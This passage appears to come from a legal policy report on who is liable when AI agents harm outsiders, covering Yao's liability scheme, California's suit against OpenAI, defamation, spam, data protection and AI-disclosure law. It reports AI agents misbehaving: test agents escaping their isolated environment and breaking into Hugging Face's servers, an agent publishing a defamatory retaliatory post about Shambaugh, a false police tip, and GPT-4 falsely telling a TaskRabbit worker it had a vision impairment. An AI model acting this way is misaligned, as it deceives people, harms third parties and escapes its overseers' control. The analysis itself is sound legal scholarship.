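Yao proposes to use these old doctrines together, choosing among them according to how the person and the agent had divided the planning. The evidence is the interaction log, a time-stamped record of instructions, tool calls and approvals. A court would examine the specific step that caused the harm and ask four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
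- Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Did the step stay within the permissions that the agent had?
- Was the step irreversible, legally significant or likely to affect outsiders, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

If the agent took an unauthorised step towards the user's goal, Yao applies the rule for independent contractors. The user is generally not liable, and the developer or deployer who gave the agent so much freedom is. If the agent replaced the user's goal with another, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for leaving one's work to pursue one's own ends. The user is then no longer liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. If a professional follows an AI system's advice, as lawyers did when they filed a brief citing cases ChatGPT had invented, responsibility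 depends on whether the system made its uncertainty clear.

The table applies the scheme to three cases. The results for Davos and Shambaugh are Yao's own, and the result for the false police tip comes from applying the same questions.

| Case | What the log would show | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Davos sponsorship | An unauthorised means to an authorised goal | Developer, tool provider or deployer, with a share for the user if the user knowingly gave the agent power to make contracts |
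| False tip to the Philadelphia police | An unauthorised means, since the task was to perform example tasks on web pages | Anthropic, as both developer and operator |
| Attack on Shambaugh | A departure from the goal when the agent wrote the post, and an unauthorised means when it published the post | Perhaps the developer or deployer first; the operator according to the freedom granted and the warning signs ignored |

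The scheme works best in the police tip case, where one company filled every role and kept the log. It also sensibly applies to single steps rather than whole incidents, since an operator may be blameless for one step and careless about the next.

Yao's account deals less well with Kolt's objection about supervision. It moves liability away from the user when the agent uses unauthorised means or substitutes a different goal, so someone who gives a vague instruction and stops watching is less likely to be liable than someone who approves each step. Yao adds that operators who knowingly grant autonomy or ignore warnings should bear some of the blame. In the Shambaugh case, the argument for holding the operator liable rests almost entirely on that addition, which is ordinary negligence.

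The phrase "developer or deployer" also leaves it unclear who is liable when several parties build an agent, although it suits a company that sells a finished one. With OpenClaw, one company trains the model, volunteers write the framework, and the operator connects the accounts and writes the personality file. The operator is both the user, whom Yao's rules tend to release from liability, and the person who built the agent's "capability space", whom the rules hold liable.

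The log also won't always show whether the agent had changed its goal. The agent may have attacked Shambaugh to get the code accepted, or it may have adopted a new goal of retaliating, and its stated reasons aren't reliable evidence of which. Reed and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of its reasoning may have no connection with how it reached its decision. Yao proposes that when logs are missing, courts should presume the worst of whoever controlled the record-keeping. That works against a company but is little use against an anonymous operator. Yao acknowledges that the framework hasn't yet been tested against the outcomes of real cases.

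### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI was testing experimental models when hundreds of agents escaped their isolated environment. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. According to the state, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

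California Attorney General Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safeguards and by other unlawful or unfair conduct. He also claims that its practices are a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

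OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports that OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. His reply could help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's standard, but it would also make it much harder to argue that the problem was a surprise.

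The suit is the clearest test so far of whether a developer is legally responsible for what its agents do to third parties. But OpenAI was also the operator. It set the task, ran the agents and removed the usual protections, so a win for California would not establish that a developer is liable when a customer's agent writes to a stranger. The state is asking for an order to change OpenAI's practices, for penalties and for the company's profits from the risky conduct, none of which would compensate a person harmed by an agent.

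Private groups have brought similar cases. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit law group sued OpenAI over the same attack in September. The four nonprofits that filed the November complaint are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law, and cite the false tip to the Philadelphia police as one example. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they themselves lost money or property. An organisation that objects to a false tip sent to somebody else may be unable to show this, and its case could then fail before the court considers who is responsible for agents.

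### A defamation claim over the attack on Shambaugh

If Shambaugh sued in the United States over the blog post, he would have to show that the defendant, with the required degree of fault, communicated to others a false statement of fact about him that harmed his reputation. Courts protect opinion, so the accusations of prejudice and insecurity would probably not count by themselves. His claim would rest mainly on the details that the agent invented and presented as fact. In many states he would have one year from publication, until February 2027, to sue.

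The fault Shambaugh would have to prove depends on whether he is a private person or a public figure. A private person generally has to show only that the defendant was negligent about the truth. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Shambaugh would probably count as a private person. He maintains widely used software, but he became well known because of the attack, and the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants can't make someone a public figure by defaming them.

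If the operator ordered the post, the case against them is simple. If the agent acted alone, a negligence claim still looks reasonably strong, because the operator wrote or accepted a combative personality file, told the agent to blog and not to ask before responding, and read nothing before publication. If California law applied, AB 316 would prevent the operator from blaming the agent's autonomy.

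A claim that required actual malice would probably fail, because an operator who never read the statement can't have doubted it. The rule is meant to protect journalists who make honest mistakes, but here it would protect an operator for not checking what the agent wrote. Shambaugh's best argument is that the operator left the post online after learning of the angry reactions. Under a traditional rule, someone who knows of a defamatory notice on property they control, and unreasonably leaves it there, can be liable as if they had published it. How far that rule applies to websites is unsettled, but an operator who controls the agent's account is a better candidate for it than most.

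To hold a model developer liable, Shambaugh would first have to find out which company's model wrote the post, since the operator switched between several. He would then have to show that the developer was at fault. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. Readers of the agent's post had no such reason for doubt, and some sided with the agent.

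A German court took a much stricter view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. But Google had put the summaries on its own page, whereas the developer of the model behind the attack only supplied text to software that someone else ran.

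A pending case may show whether a US developer has any legal duty to the people its model describes. A woman sued OpenAI in April over false psychological reports that her former boyfriend had produced with ChatGPT and sent to her family and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Like Shambaugh, she was the target of the text and not the customer, though in her case a person requested and sent the reports.

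The operator and the developer might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law under which neither a provider nor a user of an online service counts as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". The operator could argue that the words came from the developer's model, and the developer that they came from the operator's instructions. A court could reject both arguments, because the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. No court has yet settled how the definition applies to text that a model writes.

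**The framework author.** OpenClaw's developers wrote nothing about Shambaugh, and product liability doesn't normally cover harm to reputation. The operator's personality file lacked OpenClaw's default line about checking before public actions, but Shambaugh could argue that the software itself should have held posts for review. That would be a new kind of claim against people who give their code away.

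GitHub, which hosted the blog, has the strongest defence. Section 230 protects it as long as someone else provided the post, and the operator counts as someone else even if an agent chose the words. US courts have held since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that this protection continues after the victim complains. In the EU, a host that learns of illegal content must remove it promptly or lose its immunity, so a European in Shambaugh's position could at least make the host either take the post down or defend it in court.

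## Do laws on spam and personal data cover messages that an agent decides to send?

Laws on spam and personal data mostly cover an agent's message if the message sells something. US and European rules on email advertising apply however the sender picked the recipient, so an agent's sales pitch has to meet the same conditions as a company's. Those rules usually don't cover a thank-you note. In the EU and the UK, data protection law covers much of what the advertising rules leave out, because it governs the use of a person's address whatever the message is about. The United States has no general data protection law of this kind, and its federal spam law doesn't let recipients sue.

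### The US law on commercial email

The U.S. *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* allows anyone to email advertisements to strangers without asking first. The sender information must be accurate, and the subject line must not mislead. The email must also make clear that it is an advertisement, give a valid postal address, and offer a way to opt out that works for at least 30 days. After an opt-out, the sender has ten business days to stop.

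Most of these duties apply only to commercial messages, meaning those whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. Congress's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* adds that a link to a company's website does not by itself make a message commercial. The Federal Trade Commission, the main enforcer, tells businesses that the act covers single emails as well as bulk mail and has no exception for mail between businesses. An email that mixes advertising with other content counts as commercial if a reasonable reader would think its main purpose is to advertise. If an agent's email praises someone's research for two paragraphs and then offers to work for $25, it is probably still an advertisement.

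The act applies to anyone who "initiates" a message, which means originating it, transmitting it, or procuring its transmission. Procuring means intentionally paying or inducing another person to send the message on one's behalf. More than one person can initiate the same email. A company that only carries the email automatically, to recipients another person has chosen, does not initiate it.

The FTC says each unlawful email can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, and that senders may also have to compensate consumers for lost time. Actual penalties are far lower. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Gets Record Penalty in CAN-SPAM Enforcement Action* reports a record of $2.95 million, about the maximum for 56 emails, paid by the company Verkada after the FTC accused it of flooding prospective customers with email and ignoring opt-outs.

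Under the act, state attorneys general can sue for up to $250 per email and internet access providers for up to $100, but recipients can't sue. Congress also overrode state laws on commercial email, except where they prohibit falsity or deception. California uses that exception to let recipients claim $1,000 for each deceptive advertisement, and Crowell & Moring's *Report as Spam?* warns marketers of a new wave of class actions there. A Californian who received an honest but unwanted offer from an agent couldn't claim this money, because the state law can only cover deception.

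### Consent in the EU and the UK

In the EU, by contrast, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires a business to get a person's consent before sending them marketing by email. The main exception is for existing customers. A company that got a customer's address while selling them something may advertise its own similar products, if it offered an opt-out at the time and offers one again in every message. This exception doesn't cover an agent writing to strangers. The directive also prohibits marketing email that hides who sent it.

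The consent rule protects individuals, and each country decides how far to protect companies. Germany generally requires consent from companies too. The UK doesn't, although it treats sole traders as individuals. In the UK, an agent would therefore need consent before sending an offer to a freelance writer, but not to a professor with a university address.

British regulators also define marketing more broadly than US law does. Their definition includes promoting an organisation's aims, so charities and political parties need consent too. A new exception lets charities write to their existing supporters without it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Someone who suffers damage from unlawful marketing can also claim compensation.

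### Data protection duties toward the recipient

An address that identifies a person is personal data, even if it appears on a public page. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it require a legal basis for collecting and using such an address. Without consent, an operator would normally rely on "legitimate interests". Under the test set out in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), the operator must identify a clear interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's own interests do not outweigh it.

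The answer depends largely on what the person could expect when the address became public. A charity's press officer expects emails from strangers, but Rob Pike's email address wasn't shown on the normal page. Willison found that the agent had opened one of Pike's code contributions on GitHub and added ".patch" to the URL, which reveals the email address. In December 2024, the French data protection authority fined the company Kaspr €240,000 for a similar practice: collecting contact details that LinkedIn users had chosen to hide from most people.

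The operator must also tell people that it has their data. If it uses an address to write to someone, it must do this in the first message at the latest. It must say who the controller is (the person or organisation responsible for the data), why the address is being used, and where it came from. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), confirms that this duty applies even when the operator has no direct relationship with the person. It calls using people's data without telling them "invisible processing", and says they can't exercise their rights if they don't know that someone has their data.

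One of those rights is the right to object, which the first message must also mention. An operator must always stop marketing to someone who objects. For other messages, an operator that relies on legitimate interests must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Recipients can complain to the regulator for free or sue for damages, including for distress, but they must prove that they suffered harm.

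None of this applies to purely personal or household activity, so someone whose agent asks a garden secretary about a free plot is probably exempt. Someone whose agent looks for paying customers is not.

### AI voices on the telephone

US law on phone calls is much stricter than its law on email. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires callers to get consent before calling a mobile phone with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", except in emergencies. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial under the act, weeks after a call with a cloned voice of President Biden urged New Hampshire voters to skip a primary. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully.

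This consent rule applies even if the caller is not selling anything. An agent that phoned an American programmer's mobile without consent to say thank you in a synthetic voice would therefore break federal law, while the same words in an email would be legal. The act gives less protection against text messages, restricting them mainly when the sender uses an automatic dialling system. Since *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), that has meant equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence, which does not describe an agent that looks up one person's number.

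In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the act. A court could now disagree with the FCC's 2024 ruling, although it is hard to see how a synthetic voice could be anything but artificial. The FCC also proposed specific consent and disclosure rules for AI-generated calls in August 2024, but it does not appear to have adopted them.

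### Three messages under these rules

The table assumes that each law applies to the sender and recipient, wherever they actually were.

| Message | US CAN-SPAM Act | EU and UK marketing rules | EU and UK data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note to Rob Pike | Outside, because it promotes no commercial product | Probably outside, because it advertises nothing | Inside. The note had to explain where the address came from and mention the right to object |
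| iLands offer of paid work | Inside. It needs a postal address, an opt-out and a clear sign that it is an advertisement | Inside. An individual must consent first; the rule for companies varies by country | Inside, with a right to object that the sender can't override |
| AI Village's pitch to charities | Probably outside, because a nonprofit was promoting a free tool | Marketing in the UK, but an incorporated charity's consent is unnecessary; uncertain in the EU | Inside if the address identifies a person, outside if it is a general mailbox |

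The note to Pike named AI Village, linked to its website and warned that an AI system had written it and that conversations would be public. That was more open than most spam, but the note did not explain how the agent had found the address or mention any right to object. A European who received the same note might still have no claim, because Sage, which runs AI Village, is an American nonprofit. The GDPR mainly applies to organisations outside the EU when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, and sending a thank-you note does neither.

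Whether CAN-SPAM covers the iLands emails depends on what each agent wrote. Koebler lists an offer to check an article for $20, which is plainly commercial. The act probably doesn't cover the emails in which agents only asked Jeff Sebo questions or begged for money. An agent could avoid the act by opening with a friendly question and holding back its offer until the person replies, though a court might look at the whole exchange.

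The invented endorsements in the third message could have done the most harm, and none of the laws in the table covers them. CAN-SPAM regulates the sender information and subject line, and leaves false claims in the body to the general law on deceptive advertising. The FTC enforces both laws, but its authority over nonprofits is very limited, and Congress did not widen it for CAN-SPAM. Data protection law requires personal information to be accurate, but the false claim was about an organisation, Heifer International. A state attorney general could still act under state consumer law.

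### When nobody chose to send the message

All these laws were written for senders who decide to send a message. An operator could argue that they never chose to email anyone and only told an agent to earn money or reduce poverty.

The CAN-SPAM definition of "procure" supports this argument a little, because it requires intentionally paying or inducing "another person" to send the email, and an agent isn't a person. But an operator can also initiate an email by originating or transmitting it, and neither requires the operator to have picked the recipient or read the text. US law treats software as its user's tool, so the natural reading is that the operator originates whatever the agent sends.

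The exemption for companies that merely carry email is another reason for a court to treat an agent's choice of recipient as the operator's. The exemption applies when "another person" has identified the recipients. If an agent's choice were nobody's choice, Gmail would lose the exemption for every advertisement that an agent sent through it, which Congress can't have intended. No court appears to have decided the point. The British regulations are clearer because they prohibit instigating unlawful marketing email as well as transmitting it.

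An operator who did not know that its agent was breaking the law has a better defense against paying money than against an order to stop. Neither the FTC nor a state has to prove that the defendant knew about the violation to get an injunction under CAN-SPAM. To get damages, a state must show that the defendant knew or that the circumstances made the violation obvious, and the FTC has a similar burden when it seeks civil penalties. An operator whose agent starts advertising overnight might therefore owe nothing for the first few emails. The operator can no longer claim ignorance once complaints arrive, or earlier if it told the agent to find customers and gave it a mailbox.

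Courts may also reduce the damages awarded to a state if the defendant had reasonable procedures for preventing violations. An operator who checks the email an agent sends is therefore better off than one who ignores it. Treating unsupervised agents like independent contractors would instead give operators a reason not to supervise them.

The opt-out rule fits agents less well. It binds the "sender", defined as a person who initiates the message and whose product or service it promotes. On iLands, that could be the platform or the user who created the agent. If each user is a separate sender, an opt-out stops only that user's agents, and the rest of the platform's 27,000 agents may keep writing. The option to unsubscribe from all of iLands would then go beyond what the act requires. If iLands is the sender, one opt-out covers all the agents, but about 80 more emails could lawfully arrive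 in the ten business days allowed for honoring it, at the rate Sebo was receiving them.

Another provision punishes senders of unlawful advertising more heavily if they knew that software had generated the addresses by combining names, letters or numbers "into numerous permutations". AI Village's agents invented most of the addresses they used. Guessing one plausible address for a charity's director hardly counts as numerous permutations, but trying twenty variants until an email doesn't bounce is much closer to what the provision describes.

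Under data protection law, the controller is whoever decides why and how personal data is used. When an employee secretly uses the employer's data for private ends, European regulators treat the employee as a controller. An agent can't be a controller, so responsibility stays with a person or organisation. Where a platform and its user both shape what an agent does, they may be joint controllers. In a 2018 case about Facebook pages, the EU's Court of Justice found that a page's administrator shared responsibility with Facebook for visitors' data, partly because the administrator had set the criteria for the visitor statistics. An iLands user who writes an agent's goal is in a similar position.

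The GDPR also requires a controller to specify its purpose when it collects the data, and "Do random acts of kindness" specifies very little. An operator can't easily tell people why it wants their addresses, or weigh its interests against theirs, before the agent has decided whom to write to and why. The operator would have to narrow the goal or make the agent stop and justify each new use. Either would remove some of the freedom that makes an agent useful.

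### What regulators have said about agents

In January 2026, the ICO said it expects agents to find new ways of using personal information, including seeking it out without the person's knowledge. It warned organisations against defining their purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do. It also argued that organisations can't blame the agent, because although they may not fully control how it behaves, they control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

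That is a sound answer to an operator who says they never chose to send a message, since they did choose to run the agent, but it has limited legal force. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* points out that the report expressly isn't guidance or a formal regulatory position. The ICO has promised firmer guidance on automated decisions, and TechRound (2026) reports that it opened a consultation on 31 March. The rules on automated decisions concern those with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Deciding to send an unwanted email seldom has such effects, so the new guidance may do little for recipients.

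The AEPD's guidelines followed in February 2026. They treat an agent as a means that the controller has chosen, and give each company the role it would have if people did the same work. An organisation needs no new legal basis if an agent merely replaces an employee who booked travel using the same data, but it does need one if the agent collects data about additional people or uses data for new purposes. The guidelines discuss agents that send email mainly as a confidentiality risk, because an agent may send private information to the wrong place. They do not cover household use, so they do not apply to most people who run OpenClaw at home for themselves.

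The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has also insisted that people remain accountable as AI becomes more autonomous, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*.

The FTC has been less specific. In its CAN-SPAM guide, it does not mention AI agents, but it tells companies that they "can't contract away" their responsibility by hiring someone else to send their email. Presumably they can't avoid it by using software either. The agency's enforcement has concentrated on protecting buyers of AI products. For example, in August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold software for automated sales calls, over promises about how much customers would earn. The FTC does not appear to have brought a CAN-SPAM case over emails that an agent chose to send.

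### Should the rules cover mail that sells nothing?

Reading an unwanted email takes the same time whether or not it advertises something. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year and earned its senders about $200 million. Slawson (2024) notes that most of the $20 billion was lost productivity. In 2003 Congress could reasonably concentrate on advertising, because few people without something to sell had a reason to write to thousands of strangers. An agent with a vague goal and a cheap model can now write to thousands of strangers for no commercial reason.

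emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* proposes a different test, under which an email is almost certainly spam if no human decided that it should be sent. This would cover the note to Pike, but taken literally it would also cover password resets and out-of-office replies. A workable rule would have to be narrower. It could apply to a first, unsolicited message whose recipient was chosen by software and not approved by a person, and require the operator to give a real contact address and honour opt-outs. Recipients would have trouble proving that nobody had approved a message, so the operator would have to keep records.

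In the United States, the main objection is based on the First Amendment, which protects commercial advertising less than other speech. In *Jaynes v. Commonwealth* (2008), Virginia's Supreme Court struck down a state law against bulk email with false sender information because it also covered anonymous political and religious messages. A rule for all automated mail could similarly cover a tenants' group whose agent writes to every city councillor, or a patient whose agent looks for others with the same rare disease. These people have little money or time, and an agent may be their only practical way to reach an audience.

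The objection is much stronger against a consent requirement than against an opt-out. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them advertisements they considered sexually provocative. The householder, not the government, made the decision, and the Court held that nobody has a right to press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient. An opt-out from automated mail would work the same way. A duty to publish the operator's name and address is riskier because the Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995).

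The ban on artificial voices shows that a rule can cover non-commercial messages and survive a free-speech challenge. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court removed an exception for collecting government debts because it favoured one kind of speech, but left the rest of the ban in place, including for political calls. Courts might not accept an equally strict rule for email, though, because a ringing phone is more intrusive.

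Recipients would also have to opt out separately with each operator. A national do-not-email list would avoid that. Congress asked the FTC to plan one in 2003, but the FTC advised against it the following year, partly because spammers could use the list to find working addresses, which is still a risk today. Without such a list, extending the opt-out would help people like Sebo, who hear repeatedly from the same platform, but not Pike, who got a single email.

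## Must an agent say that it is an AI?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has usually required AI agents to disclose that they are AI. This duty falls on whoever supplies the agent, not the person who runs it. The United States has no general federal duty, and state laws mostly cover sales, elections and companion chatbots. In most of the United States, an agent that someone assembles at home from free software can therefore write to a stranger without disclosing that it is an AI. Such an agent may also fall outside the EU rule.

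### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The first paragraph of *Article 50*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into use under their own name, even for free. Providers may leave out the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that the system is an AI. There is also an exception for criminal investigations.

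The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change this duty. The only part of Article 50 it changed was the paragraph on codes of practice. *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) confirms that the starting date stayed the same. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, but someone reading an email wouldn't see such a mark.

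The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explicitly apply the disclosure duty to agents. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people, it should build and instruct the agent to disclose this wherever contact with people is reasonably likely. An AI label at the top of an email is one of the Commission's examples of sufficient disclosure. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant". The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks.

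The guidelines aren't binding, and the requirement to name the person behind the agent goes beyond the wording of Article 50(1), which mentions only the AI. A provider could challenge the requirement in court.

The Commission reads the exception for obvious cases as covering only situations with "almost no doubt left". Most people know that agents exist but may not recognise one in their inbox. The duty to disclose doesn't apply if a person properly reviews the agent's text and sends it as the main correspondent. An operator who could have read the draft but didn't can't rely on this.

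The Commission requires a system to be capable of a two-way exchange to count as interacting with a person. It is unclear whether an agent that submits a police tip through a web form and moves on has interacted with the detective who reads it.

### An agent that someone runs at home

The AI Act exempts private individuals from the duties it places on users of AI systems ("deployers") if their use is purely personal. This exemption doesn't affect Article 50(1), which applies to providers. If someone has the agent in Google's Chrome browser write to a garden secretary in the EU, Google must have designed the agent to tell her that she is dealing with an AI.

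Article 50 is harder to apply to OpenClaw. Free software has no general exemption from Article 50, but the Commission exempts suppliers of free components that are not themselves AI systems. OpenClaw's developers could argue that a framework without a model is only a component. A regulator could reply that it is complete except for the choice of model. If the developers won, the provider might be the person who assembled the system. The personal-use exemption would not remove that person's duties as a provider, because it covers only deployers. Still, a regulator seems unlikely to pursue a hobbyist over an email about a vegetable plot.

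An operator can also remove the AI notice that a provider has built in. In a framework like OpenClaw, the notice might be an instruction in an editable text file, and Article 50(1) doesn't require a private user to keep it there.

### Disclosure laws in the United States

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, covers online accounts that run entirely or almost entirely without a person. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) explains that the law applies only if the person using the bot intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity. The purpose must be to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator who never thought about disclosure has no such intent. The law also gives deceived people no right of their own to sue, as Mondaq points out.

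A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have extended the duty to anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously with another person, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. The bill would have covered the email to the garden secretary. A committee shelved it in August 2025, and that legislative session has since ended.

DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares the other state laws on commercial bots. Maine's is the broadest, and a claimant there does not have to prove that the bot actually misled anyone. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, and that those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect.

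| Law | Who must disclose, and when | Does it cover an email from an agent run at home? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | The provider, by the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Yes if a company supplied the agent; uncertain if the operator assembled it |
| California bot law | Anyone who uses a bot to deceive people about a purchase or a vote | Only if the operator intends to deceive |
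| Maine | Anyone who uses a bot in trade with consumers, if they might take it for a human | Only if the agent is doing business with a consumer |
| New Jersey | Anyone who uses a bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate, at the start | Only if the agent is selling or advertising these |
| Utah | Sellers, when a consumer clearly asks; some licensed professionals without being asked | Only if the agent is selling and the recipient asks |
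| Companion chatbot laws | Companies whose chatbots keep up a relationship with the user | No, because the recipient isn't using a companion product |

Colorado's AI Act, as it stood in January, added a disclosure duty for systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so the duty did not cover ordinary emails. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices. The law firm DLA Piper thinks this will often require a company to tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot, but only in commerce and only if knowing this would affect their choices. A garden enquiry, a thank-you note and a blog post attacking a programmer fall outside these American rules.

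### Denying it when asked

The best-known case of an AI system lying about what it was comes from tests of GPT-4 that OpenAI reported in 2023. ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran the tests. Its *The TaskRabbit example* describes how the testers told the model to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. They gave the model a debit card, the fake name Mary Brown, and a login for TaskRabbit, where people offer to do odd jobs.

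The model offered $20, and a worker opened the account. Logging in required solving more puzzles, so the model asked the worker for help with those too. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, then replied, "No, I'm not a robot. I have a vision impairment". The worker solved the puzzle.

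The model had more help than most retellings suggest. A researcher carried out its browsing commands by hand and at one point replaced its reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve captchas. The last puzzle expired before the model could submit the answer. The published log contains no instruction to lie, but ARC Evals withheld the exact prompts, and supplying a fake name at least nudged the model toward lying. Utah's duty to answer honestly would not have helped the worker, because it protects consumers and the worker was selling a service.

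More recent tests suggest that whether a model discloses that it is an AI depends heavily on the role its prompt assigns. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models disclosed that they were AIs in at least 99.8% of responses under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% when they were assigned a professional role. For a neurosurgeon role, telling the model to answer honestly about its true nature raised the rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%. Operators often give agents a name and a personality, so a provider who tests an agent without them may wrongly conclude that it discloses reliably.

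### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with members of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

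According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software assigned each post at random to one of three conditions, and language models wrote 16 candidate replies. Another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. After leaving out posts that were later deleted, the researchers analysed 478.

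| Who or what wrote the comment | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Models given only the post | 17% |
| Models also given the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, guessed from past posts | 18% |
| A model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

Profiling people made almost no difference. The models were much more persuasive than ordinary users, but the study can't show how much of that gap came from hiding the AI, because no account disclosed it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts also invented experiences, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Invented experiences may persuade people for reasons unrelated to how well a model argues. The researchers reported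 that no user said they suspected an AI had written the comments.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Its ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

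Today's disclosure laws might not have prevented any of this. California's law would not have applied because the accounts weren't selling anything or campaigning in an election. The AI Act does not apply to systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, and the Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human. Research ethics rules still apply to such studies, but they were not enough to prevent what happened in Zurich.

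### What disclosure does to persuasion and trust

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the notice varied. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. The third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

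Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The study ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing the instructions cut the increase to 6.3 points.

The label may have failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI. Someone who receives a well-written email may not know that an AI wrote it, so the result doesn't apply directly to agents that write to strangers. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) is closer to that situation, because its participants read policy messages with different authorship labels. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how much the messages changed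 participants' views.

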